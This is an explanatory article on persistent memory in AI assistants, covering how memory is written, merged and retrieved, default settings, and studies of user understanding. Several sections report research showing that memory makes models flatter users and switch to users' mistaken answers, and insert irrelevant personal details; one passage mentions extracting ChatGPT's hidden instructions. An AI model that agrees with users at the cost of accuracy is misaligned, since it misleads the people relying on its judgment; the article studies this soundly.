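# What users need to know about persistent memory in AI assistants

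## What is persistent memory, and how does it reach an answer?

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant keeps after one conversation ends and can use in later ones. For example, a diet or travel plan that someone mentioned in passing can affect replies months later. Without persistent memory, an assistant starts every conversation with no information from earlier ones. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models, which are programs trained on a vast body of text to reply to what people type. OpenAI began testing persistent memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and Anthropic and Google have since added their own versions.

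*Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post announcing its newest memory system, compares replies with and without memory to the same request. A user asks for help planning a work trip to Singapore in July, with a few free days at the end. The reply without memory is a competent itinerary for any visitor. It covers the Marina Bay waterfront, dinner at a hall of eighty-odd food stalls, Chinatown and Little India, then the botanic gardens or the resort island of Sentosa. It also suggests packing a light layer for strong air-conditioning. The reply with memory gives a whole day to the wildlife parks at Mandai, keeps outdoor walks to the early morning and evening, advises against Sentosa, and ranks the food halls last of five options. It also recommends choosing a hotel with air-conditioning.

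The user stated none of those preferences in the request. According to OpenAI, they came from earlier travel planning, in which the user had shown they liked wildlife photography, hotels with strong air-conditioning and quiet dinners. The reply also recommends restaurants that take reservations because the user dislikes cramped seating when dining alone, a preference not on OpenAI's list. Someone who had forgotten mentioning this and didn't know the assistant kept notes could easily take the recommendation for a shrewd guess.

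A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Chatting with the model does not change them. Memory changes the context window, which is the text the model receives when it writes a reply. This text includes the developer's instructions, the current conversation and any memory the system adds. The context window held the same Singapore question for both itineraries, and for the personal one it also held notes about the user. OpenAI does not name the model behind either reply, but a single model with unchanged weights could have written both.

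One feature for people who switch to Claude is a prompt that they paste into their old assistant. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced it in March 2026 in *9 posts tagged “llm-memory”*, a series on his weblog. Users request every stored memory in a single block, in their own words where possible, ready to copy into Claude. The memories one company's product has stored about a person can therefore move to a competitor's by copy and paste, with no change to either model.

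### From a remark to a reply

A remark in one conversation goes through four steps before it affects a later conversation. The system stores information from the remark, merges or revises it, selects it for a new request, and places it in the context window, where it shapes the reply.

The writing step is easiest to see in the first version of ChatGPT's memory. In February 2024 Willison got ChatGPT to print its hidden instructions, which included a tool named "bio". A tool here is a command that a model can issue by writing text in a set form. The instructions told the model to address a message to "bio" containing whatever it was to keep, and explained that the text would appear in the context of future conversations. So the model wrote the note itself, during the chat. It mostly did so on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July, though OpenAI also let it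 save details without being asked. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), that it was steering the model away from noting sensitive matters such as health unless the user asked.

In the 2026 system, a background process instead reads many conversations and writes a description of the user from them. It does this without a request from the user, and the writing isn't tied to any particular moment in a chat.

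Merging and revising became necessary because notes written one at a time go out of date and conflict with each other. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a list that held both "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". In another of the company's examples, a user who has returned from Singapore wants take-out. With the old note, "You're going to Singapore in July", still in place, the model assumes it is 5:19 on a Sunday morning in Singapore and lists places there that stay open all night. After the background process changes the note to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", the model lists restaurants near the user's home in Portola Valley, California.

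OpenAI describes the outcome of this step but not the rule behind it, so users cannot predict when the system will treat a fact as expired. A fact tied to a calendar date is an easy case, but many life changes leave no date in the record. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of how Gemini uses personal data, acknowledges that the model will not always register a divorce or a death.

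The assistant then selects what to use from the store, which can be far larger than the model's context window. Gemini 3 has a context window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Venkatachary writes that one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google uses a technique it calls context packing, which finds the relevant pieces, condenses them, and puts only those in front of the model. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, for example, the model searches recent emails for the trip and runs further searches for things like past restaurant reservations. It can also draw on photos, earlier Gemini chats, Google searches and YouTube history. The results go into the context window along with the question.

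Some products select differently. When Willison compared ChatGPT and Claude in September 2025, ChatGPT automatically added details of previous conversations to the start of each new one. The version of Claude he could use started each conversation without such details. When the user invoked memory, it used one tool to search past conversations by topic and another to fetch recent ones. Willison preferred Claude's design because he could see from the tool calls when old material entered the conversation and what it was. Users get no such sign when the system loads text before the first message.

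Willison found one reassuring detail in an analysis of ChatGPT by Shlok Khemani, who reverse-engineers such systems. The block of recent conversations that ChatGPT loaded contained the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. Willison often opened a fresh chat when the model got stuck on a programming bug, and he had worried that memory would carry the bad reasoning into the new chat. That was less likely with only his own messages in the block.

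ChatGPT now also searches a user's history, but only when earlier context is likely to improve the answer, according to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*.

In the last step, the model writes its reply from everything in the window. Willison quotes two security researchers, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who point out that language models have no mechanism for marking some tokens as more authoritative than others. The model receives a note from last spring and a sentence the user just typed as parts of one sequence. Developers can label the note and train the model to treat it with care, but nothing in the architecture guarantees that the model will apply a relevant note, ignore an irrelevant one, or mention that it used either.

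A note can also affect the answer before the model starts writing it. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT may use remembered details in a web search, for example by adding a location or a dietary preference to a query about restaurants. Memory then influences which pages the model reads as well as how it words what it found. In the take-out example, the two lists have no restaurant in common because each was based on a different city.

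### Where the information sits

"Memory" in a settings menu can refer to several stores, which differ in who writes them and in how much a user sees.

A saved memory is a separate entry about the user that is listed in the settings and can be deleted individually. The assistant creates one when the user asks or when the model selects a detail to keep. A background profile is a description of the user that the system writes and revises from past chats without being asked. In ChatGPT, it is prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. The user sees an overview of it on the memory summary page, which may leave things out.

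Chat-history retrieval searches old conversations without changing them and adds relevant passages to the context window. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* gives the example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI warns there that ChatGPT does not retain every detail of past chats, and recommends a saved memory for anything that must always be available. The settings do not match these distinctions closely, because a single switch, "Reference chat history", controls both the use of past conversations and the information the system has derived from them.

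The remaining store is files and connected apps. ChatGPT can draw on documents in the user's Library and on Gmail if the user has connected it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* show that the range of apps users can connect grew during the autumn of 2026, with iCloud Mail and Calendar added on October 27. Unlike the other stores, this one holds information that the user never told the assistant. Other people wrote much of it, and a receipt in an inbox may be for a present rather than for the user.

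The same fact can be in several of these places at once. An allergy mentioned in a chat stays in the transcript, may become a saved memory, may enter the background profile, and may also be in an email to a restaurant.

Memory belongs to an account, not a person. Since late October 2026, ChatGPT's phone apps have let someone stay signed in to two accounts, each with its own chats and memory, so the system treats that person as two users. Conversely, Venkatachary reports that when a household shares an account, Gemini may attribute one family member's interests to another. When an assistant greets someone by mentioning their projects, it has loaded the notes saved under the signed-in account, and it would do the same for anyone else using that account.

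Memory can also be partitioned within an account. OpenAI added project-only memory in August 2025. Chats in a project with this setting can draw on each other but not on anything outside the project, and outside chats cannot draw on them. Locked chats, introduced in October 2026, can read from regular memory, but new messages in them are not added to it.

Custom instructions, like memory, are text about the user that influences many conversations. The user writes them to tell ChatGPT what to take into account and how to respond, and they stay the same until the user changes them. A background profile is different because the system writes it and can change it overnight.

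When a model refers to something from twenty minutes earlier in the same chat, the words are still in the context window. They become persistent memory only if the system stores them or retrieves them for a later chat. Users can prevent this with a temporary chat, which does not add to memory but may still read from it. In 2024, OpenAI told users that temporary chats would not use memory. Users now choose before the chat starts whether it can draw on existing memories, and have to select "Unpersonalized" to keep them out. Those who know only the old rule may wrongly assume that temporary chats always exclude their memories.

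People can most easily confuse memory with training on user chats, because in both cases the company keeps what a person typed and uses it later. Training changes the model's weights when a developer prepares a new version. It uses material from many people, and the results reach everyone who uses that version. Memory changes the context window for a single account, and can do so in the next chat.

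ChatGPT has separate controls for memory and training. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information for training if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise, education or healthcare workspaces. Users can therefore opt out of training while keeping memory on, and turning memory off does not opt them out of training.

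Google sets a different limit on training data. Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, Venkatachary writes, but Google does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that helped to answer them. Under this policy, Google can train on a passage from an email only if Gemini used it to answer a question.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

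OpenAI began testing its saved memories system with a small portion of free and paying users on February 13, 2024, and dates the launch to April of that year. In September 2024, the company extended the system to all free users and to the Plus, Team and Enterprise plans, and added a "Memory updated" notice that appeared in the chat when the model stored something.

In a larger change on April 10, 2025, ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, first for Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI described the addition at the time as "insights" gathered from past chats. It later gave the process its present name, dreaming, which means the background synthesis of memory from chat history. Willison, who follows these products closely, wrote that the nearest thing to an official announcement he could find was a Twitter post. In June 2025, free users received a lighter version that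 gave short-term continuity based on recent conversations.

For the following year, dreaming supplemented the list of saved memories because, OpenAI now says, it was never good enough to work alone. Dreaming V3, announced on June 4, 2026, is meant to work without the list. OpenAI released it first to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States and doubled their memory capacity in the same release (OpenAI, 2026). Free accounts were to follow within weeks. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026) noted that dreaming would then record memories for free users for the first time. Cost had been the obstacle, and OpenAI says it cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth. Where the option is available, users can still go back to the old list of saved memories, so two people with the same app may have quite different kinds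 of memory.

OpenAI supports its claim of progress with test results, reported in The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The success rate for recall was 41.5 percent with the saved memories of 2024, 67.9 percent with saved memories and early dreaming combined in 2025, and 82.8 percent with the 2026 system. The score for respecting a user's preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent, and the score for keeping memories current as time passes rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent.

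These numbers depend on the scoring rule. For the recall test, OpenAI builds prompts that require a fact about the user, and rewards the model when it uses that fact correctly. In one example, the user asks which flash trigger to buy for "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the model explains how to check cameras, housings and flashes for compatibility. With memory, it names the user's camera and both flashes, and recommends one part by its product code.

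That is a fair measure of what users most obviously want from memory, and the gain is large. Failures fell from more than half of the prompts to about one in six. But every prompt of this type calls for using memory, so the score doesn't penalize a system that would bring up the user's camera in answer to a question about tax. It also doesn't measure whether users know that a reply drew on stored information. And since the three results come from three different years, some of the improvement may come from better models rather than better memory, unless OpenAI ran the same model for all three.

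### What is on by default

Whether people know about memory depends partly on whether they ever had to switch it on. When OpenAI announced in April 2025 that ChatGPT could reference past conversations, it said this would be off by default for anyone who had already opted out of memory. This implies that it turned on automatically for everyone else on the eligible plans. OpenAI is stricter with medical and other regulated data. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, and in Enterprise accounts with a regulated workspace, the improved memory is off until an administrator makes it available. Even when someone with an ordinary account turns memory off, OpenAI may still make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

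According to The Decoder's *Google has launched a user-focused memory function for Gemini*, Google's assistant draws on past chats by default, and users who don't want this have to turn it off. It draws on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search only if the user connects them.

In September 2025, Anthropic had both the on-demand search described above and a memory summary generated from chat history. The summary was then available only to Team and Enterprise accounts and was controlled by a checkbox in the settings. Each project had a separate memory. Willison thought the summary looked much more like OpenAI's approach. The import prompt of March 2026 also suggests a similarity to that approach, since it gives Claude a ready-made set of notes about the user.

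| Assistant | Stores | Default setting | Date of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Saved memories, background profile, past chats, files, connected apps | Apparently on unless the user opts out; improved memory off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | April 2025 for the general default, October 2026 for the rest | OpenAI, OpenAI |
| Gemini | Details and preferences from past chats | On | Undated | The Decoder |
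| Gemini | Gmail, Photos, YouTube, Search | Off | January 2026 | Venkatachary |
| Claude | Search of past chats | Starts empty; searches when the user invokes memory | September 2025 | Willison |
| Claude, Team and Enterprise | Memory summary | A checkbox in the settings | September 2025 | Willison |

An assistant can store information about users without giving them a page to view it, as Microsoft's Bing did. In a remark that Willison recorded in April 2025, Mikhail Parakhin recalled that the first plan was to let users view and edit their Bing profiles. People took offense at entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so Microsoft hid the profiles.

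### Terms for the user's side

A mental model is a user's idea of how a system works, and it guides what the user expects and does. It might include the belief that a temporary chat never reads from memory, which used to be true of ChatGPT.

Perceived agency is how much a user sees the assistant as having its own aims and making its own choices. The remark about cramped seating in the Singapore reply could increase perceived agency if the user did not know where the remark came from.

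Disclosure means telling the user that memory exists, that the system stored something, or that stored information shaped a reply. The 2024 "Memory updated" notice showed users that the system had stored something, but not which later answers used it.

Inspection means letting the user see what is stored, where it came from and what it affects. A list of saved memories shows the entries, but not necessarily the conversations they came from or the replies they influenced.

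Reset means returning the assistant to the state it would be in if it had never held the information. This standard is hard to meet when the same fact, such as a user's allergy, can be in a transcript, a saved entry, a profile and an email.

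## How much does memory change what an assistant says?

In the spring of 2025, shortly after ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past conversations, Simon Willison uploaded a photo of his dog Cleo on some gravel and typed "Dress this dog in a pelican costume". ChatGPT added the costume, but also the sea, a pelican in flight and a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which he hadn't requested. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it matched the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. He told it to remove the sign and got the picture he had wanted (*I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, 2025).

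He also had ChatGPT print the summary of him that it loaded into new chats. The summary gave his home as Half Moon Bay, California, and described him as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans".

A stray sign is easy to notice and remove, but memory did more damage to a test Willison was running at about the same time. He was testing how well OpenAI's o3 model could work out where a photo was taken. He gave it an ambiguous picture of his own neighbourhood, then realized that ChatGPT could tell from earlier chats where he lived, and had to run the whole experiment again. He could not have told from the answer whether a correct guess came from the photo or from memory.

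To isolate the effect of memory, researchers give a model the same request with and without memory and compare the replies. Most supply notes they wrote or extracted themselves, because companies don't offer their memory features to outside programs. These experiments are good evidence of what models do with stored notes, but weaker evidence of how often ChatGPT or Gemini users encounter the problem in everyday use.

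### Agreement with the user

The best-studied effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested it with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an assistant, about 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, each ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" The accounts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person telling the story to be at fault. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

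With no information about the user, the models excused the user in 30 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 73 percent (GPT 4.1 Mini) of replies. Adding a short memory profile drawn from a student's chats raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (to roughly three quarters of its replies), 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change.

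The full transcripts of the same chats had much less effect on those three models (12, 2 and 4 points), possibly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize. Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction may matter more than the profile's contents. Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, rising 25 points with transcripts. It also rose 15 points with artificial conversations that contained no information about the user, so in some models part of the effect comes from putting a long text before the question.

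Tests with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 show that the problem persists in models newer than these 2025 ones, despite the GPT 5.1 result. In *Recalling Too Well*, a 2026 study from the company Writer, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues used exam questions in science and medicine and a set of moral dilemmas with a widely accepted right answer. One language model played a user with a plausible misconception and another played the assistant. The researchers fed the conversation to three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, and later gave a model the original question along with the notes each system had extracted. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

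On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer in 5.7 percent of cases when it had the full chat history, and in 18 to 41 percent when it had notes from a memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6 percent with the full history to 40.2 percent with notes from the memory system Mem0, which supplied an average of only 1.3 memories per question, or about 47 tokens.

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what the notes leave out. A transcript contains both the user's mistaken claim and the assistant's correction, but Mem0's notes seem to keep only the claim, since its rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7 percent) or criticized it (42.1 percent). Zep retained more of the assistant's side, and its rate fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent when the assistant had pushed back. Rates fell most when the user conceded the point, dropping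 to 6.9 percent with Mem0. A user who argues with an assistant and ends the chat without conceding may therefore leave only their own side of the argument in memory.

Memory had far less effect on GPT-5.2's answers to the science and medical questions, where the switching rate rose from 1.1 percent with chat history to between 2.6 and 3.7 percent with memory systems.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tested factual questions and found larger losses. The test included familiar but misleading remarks in a user's past conversations, such as the user recalling being taught at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74 percent of the factual questions correctly without memory, and between 56 and 63 percent with seven different memory systems. The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 49 percent to between 26 and 36 percent. The two studies used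 different questions and models, so they can only be compared loosely, but the results are consistent with memory having the most influence where the model is least sure of the answer. Moral and personal questions leave more room for doubt than exam questions do, and small models are unsure more often than large ones.

An earlier experiment used simulated students to test how the error affects someone learning from the assistant. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had small language models play students who questioned a larger model until they thought they knew the answer. Students whose teacher had access to a user's history were on average 10.5 percent less accurate than students of the same teacher without it. The teachers were 2024 models with at most 32 billion weights, and no human took part, so the result is a reason to repeat the experiment with people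 but doesn't yet show that they would be affected.

### Why the assistant's agreement is weak evidence

People often ask an assistant for a second opinion, which is more useful the more independently it was formed. Suppose a user complains to an assistant in March that a colleague is unreliable, and in June asks whether to trust that colleague with a project. If the March complaint is in the context window, the assistant's advice against doing so may just repeat the user's own opinion. A user who has forgotten the complaint would then mistake that advice for independent support.

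The results for GPT-5.2 on the moral questions give an estimate of how much less a user can learn from the model's agreement when it has memory. Each question had two options. Without memory, the model got 94.8 percent right, so it would agree with about 95 in 100 users who were right and 5 in 100 who were wrong. Agreement would then be about 18 times as likely when the user was right as when the user was wrong. With Mem0's notes of a mistaken user, the model got only 55.7 percent right, so it agreed with the mistaken user about 44 times in 100. Even if it also agreed with every user who was right, agreement would be only a little more than twice as likely when the user was right. Someone who began 50 percent confident could reasonably become 95 percent confident if the model agreed without memory, but at most 69 percent confident if it agreed when it had the notes.

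The exact figures come from one model, one memory system and a set of misconceptions chosen to be plausible, but the logic applies more widely. The more likely an assistant is to agree with a user who is wrong, the less the user learns when it agrees. The user learns more from disagreement, so if the assistant has a note of the user's opinion and still advises against it, the advice is worth taking seriously.

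Asking again in the same chat doesn't give an independent answer, because the stored memories are still in the context window. When Xiang and colleagues followed up with "Are you sure?", DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score fell by 10 to 28 points, depending on how it received the memories. A different company's assistant is a better check, unless the user has copied their stored memories into it.

Checking the sources can fail for a similar reason, since ChatGPT can add remembered details, such as a location or a diet, to its web searches. Suppose a user once told the assistant that a supplement had cured their insomnia, and now asks what helps with sleep. If the supplement's name goes into the search query, the results will be about that supplement. The assistant can summarize them faithfully, and the user can open each link and find that it supports the summary. The bias is in which pages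 came up, so the user would have to see the query to detect it.

OpenAI does not report how often an opinion, as opposed to a location or a diet, ends up in a query. There is some evidence from AI agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software, such as web searches. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that personal memories made these commands fail more often by biasing the details the agents filled in. In the same tests, the average rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3 percent without memory to between about 37.5 and 44.9 percent with it.

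### Details that don't belong in the answer

Willison's sign was a different kind of error from a flattering reply, because the note behind it was true but didn't belong in the picture. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this cross-domain leakage, which happens when a memory from one part of the user's life affects an answer about another. They wrote 200 test cases for leakage and 200 for sycophancy, each with a question and between 4 and 16 memories, and added 100 cases in which a good answer needed a memory. They ran 18 models and had another model grade the replies.

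The median model failed on 53 percent of the leakage cases and about 97 percent of the sycophancy cases. These rates are high partly because the researchers used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a case as failed if even one of three replies was bad. For six of the models, the table gives the failure rate for a single reply, with the three-reply figure in brackets.

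| Model | Irrelevant memory affects the reply | Sycophancy | Helpful memory missed or only partly used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% (4%) | 36% (59%) | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% (18%) | 76% (87.5%) | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 7% (13%) | 69.5% (88%) | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% (40%) | 68.5% (83.5%) | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.5% (59.5%) | 95.5% (100%) | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 55% (86%) | 99% (100%) | 5% |

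Leakage depends heavily on the model. On the same cases, Grok 4 let an irrelevant memory into more than half of its single replies, while GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than one in fifty. Sycophancy was high in every model tested, but not all of it came from memory. With memory switched off, the five models that Pulipaka and colleagues retested still failed on about 30 percent of the sycophancy cases.

In another check, they replaced the memories in each case with memories from a different case. Sycophancy rates fell from 59–100 percent to 6–42 percent. Most of these failures therefore depend on the memories being relevant to the question, not just being in the context window. Most of what an assistant stores about a person is irrelevant to most of what they ask, so everyday failure rates should be much lower than those in the table.

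An older benchmark, *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026), measured a third kind of excess, repetition. It asked models sets of related but distinct questions and scored how similar the answers were, to detect assistants that mention the same hobby in every answer. Including its tests of irrelevance and sycophancy, the benchmark had 1,700 items. Adding memory lowered the overall scores by 26 to 61 percent. GPT-4o-mini's score for variety fell from 72 to between 54 and 63 out of 100, and its score on wholly unrelated questions fell from nearly 100 to between 38 and 78.

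The result of the second comparison is partly built into the test, because a model without notes has nothing irrelevant to insert. Most of the models also date from 2024 and 2025. Hu and colleagues also describe how the failure happens. The memory systems they tested returned stored entries even when none had much to do with the question, and the models then gave those entries more than twice as much attention as the question, after allowing for length. Attention here means the measurable weight that a model internally places on each piece of text as it writes.

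Memories also go out of date. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* describes how one of the site's reporters asked ChatGPT for a picture based on what it remembered and got one with a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. Xiang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on cases where a user's preference had changed. It followed the old preference in 16 percent of cases when it could read the whole past dialogue, and in 41 percent when it was given notes from Mem0.

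### Emotional and political answers

Leakage is harder to spot when the reply doesn't mention the stored detail. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the reasoning that models write out before or alongside an answer. They collected 422 questions about matters such as careers, ethics and money that call for judgment and whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. Before each question, they added a single fact about the user, such as an age, occupation or disability. A language model labelled each reasoning step by the kind of value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or getting a task done. The researchers then measured how far the sequence of labels differed from the sequence for the same question without the fact.

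All ten kinds of fact shifted the reasoning of all four models. The standardized effects were 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Meaningless additions such as filler words and blank space had no significant effect. Disability and being transgender were among the facts that changed the reasoning most. The final answers often looked sensible, but human raters found them less helpful and more distracted.

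When memory changes a model's written reasoning, two people with the same question can get different reasons for what to do, each plausible on its own. Neither would notice without seeing the other's reply. The change doesn't prove that the advice got worse, because a model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reaches an answer.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding in which the questions have correct answers. One item describes Kevin, who unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and asks what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy. In the researchers' illustration, a model answers pride when it has a profile of a privileged user and relief when it has a profile of a disadvantaged one, although the user's circumstances have nothing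 to do with Kevin's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91 percent without a profile, 80 percent with an advantaged user's profile and 77 percent with a disadvantaged user's. Scores changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models. GPT-OSS 20B did better with a profile, improving from 64 to about 70 percent. All of these models are now old, so the result matters mainly as an early sign of what *DRIFTLENS* later found in newer ones.

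*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) is the only experiment on politics here that used ChatGPT's actual memory feature, and it is small. The researchers set up accounts for a persona with typical Republican views and one with typical Democratic views, plus an account with memory off. ChatGPT saved nothing when they repeated bare statements of these views up to ten times, and began saving only once they discussed the reasons behind them. They then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The Republican persona's answers referred more to the economy and local matters, and the Democratic persona's more to democracy and global matters. The experiment shows that stored views can affect answers on other topics, but not how strongly, because it used only eight questions and one older model (GPT-4o), and the researchers read the answers by hand.

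*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides much better data on a related question. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six current systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a user revealed political views in small talk and then asked for the assistant's own position. The views came from earlier in the same chat rather than from stored memory, so the results show what assistants do once they have such information, regardless of its source.

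The effect varied by company and topic. When users asked whether abortion should be legal, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.4 for strong liberals and 4.8 for strong conservatives, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. Google's Gemma declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strong conservatives and about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism regardless of who was asking. All six moved towards the user's taste on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. This means every system can mirror a user, and developers differ in where they prevent it.

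Jain and colleagues asked students to rate how closely a model's political explanations matched their own views. Giving the model a student's chat history made no significant difference on average. The match improved only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. A long record of someone's conversations gives an assistant more evidence for that inference.

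### Where memory makes answers better

An assistant's tendency to follow its notes also improves answers when the notes are true and relevant. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads work on personalization at OpenAI, told Axios that she had asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get for a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed it was a good idea.

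This is one anecdote from someone who builds the feature, but it is useful because it differs so clearly from the sycophancy experiments. The question depended on the user's lab results, which were missing from the request and which ChatGPT had only through memory. The nurse could also judge the result without having read the assistant's notes.

Bensal and colleagues measured the benefit of memory by repeating their experiment with a user who had been right in the earlier conversation. When the memory systems supplied notes of the user's view, models corrected their answers to between 72 and 87 percent of the moral questions they had first got wrong. For science questions they corrected 38 to 43 percent, about the same as with the full chat history. The models improved because they followed the user, which is also why they did worse when the user was wrong. They were no better at telling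 a sound belief from a mistaken one in this version of the test, so whether memory helps depends on whether the user was right.

Facts about the user are different, since the user is usually the best authority on their own allergies, equipment and plans. Claude Opus 4.5 made full use of helpful memories in 98 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 96 percent (last column of the table above). GPT-5.2, which was best at leaving out irrelevant memories, missed or only partly used a helpful one in 23 percent. Across all 18 models, however, how well a model used helpful memories was only weakly related to how well it ignored irrelevant ones, so developers don't necessarily have to give up one to get the other.

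Simple ways of reducing memory's harms also tend to reduce its benefits. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. When the model could read the full past dialogue, this raised its score by 32 points in cases where memory conflicted with evidence. But the instruction also lowered its score by 13 to 21 points, depending on the memory setup, on questions that called for personalization. Pulipaka and colleagues withheld memories whose wording wasn't similar enough to the question. At their strictest setting, leakage disappeared and sycophancy fell from 88 to 14 percent, but the models failed on 97 percent of the cases that needed a memory. When a second model chose the memories instead, leakage fell from 50 to 31 percent and failures to use a helpful memory rose from 19 to 27 percent, while sycophancy hardly changed. Sycophancy probably persisted because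 such a filter selects for relevance, and a user's earlier opinion on a question is highly relevant to it.

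## What do users think is remembered, and what is?

Users need a fairly accurate idea of what an assistant stores to judge how it might affect the answers they get. For example, someone who knows that the assistant has a note about last month's quarrel can take that into account when it sides with them. Researchers have interviewed people about how they think memory works, and have separately read the notes that ChatGPT wrote about people who donated their data. The two groups were mostly different people, so their beliefs and the notes can only be compared roughly.

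### Four ideas of how memory works

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching stored text and adding it to the context window.) The participants were aged 19 to 27 and mostly well educated, many of them in engineering, science or design. The researchers sorted the answers into four mental models but did not count how many people held each one.

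Some participants thought memory lasted only until the chat ended. One said it exists "in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". People who believe this may open a new chat to "reset" an assistant that keeps following a bad instruction. A 22-year-old designer described doing something similar after ChatGPT kept changing some code to fit their first requirement.

Starting a new chat often gets rid of a bad instruction, because it leaves the old conversation out of the context window. But it doesn't remove saved memories or a background profile, and if the instruction is in one of those, the new chat may start with it. The belief that a new chat starts with no memory was correct for ChatGPT before 2024, and still is for any assistant without persistent memory. Several participants also used other chatbots, such as Kimi, and Zhang and colleagues note that people sometimes described a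 different kind of memory from the one the interview was about.

Other participants thought memory was part of the training data. One wondered whether the company takes past chats, relabels them and puts them into the model. These participants worried that their words would become a permanent part of a system everyone uses. Memory and training are separate and have separate settings, so someone who confuses the two could switch off training and wrongly think ChatGPT had stopped keeping notes about them.

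A third group described memory as active processing. In the simplest version, the system adds the text of the dialogue to each new question, which is close to what happens within a single chat. In the most detailed version, from a 24-year-old in software engineering, the model analyses the conversation, extracts the points it needs and stores them in a separate memory. This almost exactly describes ChatGPT's saved memories. The same participant doubted that deleting a memory in the app would also delete it from the company's database.

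The fourth mental model was not knowing how memory works, and admitting it. One participant said, "I don't know how it works", and another wasn't sure whether a memory function existed. Technical background didn't always help, since a participant who worked on AI research had never used the feature. A civil engineer had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

Many participants protected themselves by leaving out sensitive details, such as bank card numbers, identity numbers, home addresses or unpublished papers. One erased anything that needed to be anonymous before pasting text into the chat. The same participant rejected memory altogether and wanted each task to be independent. These precautions work whichever mental model is right, but they also withhold information the assistant might need to answer well.

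Eighteen interviews can show that a belief exists and how it leads someone to act, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. If 10 percent of all users held a belief, a random sample of 18 would include at least one of them about 85 percent of the time. But if half the people in such a sample held it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. The sample also wasn't random. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people in Western countries would be more cautious about privacy, and note that their participants were younger and better educated than the public. The public is unlikely to understand memory much better than this group did, but these interviews can't rule that out.

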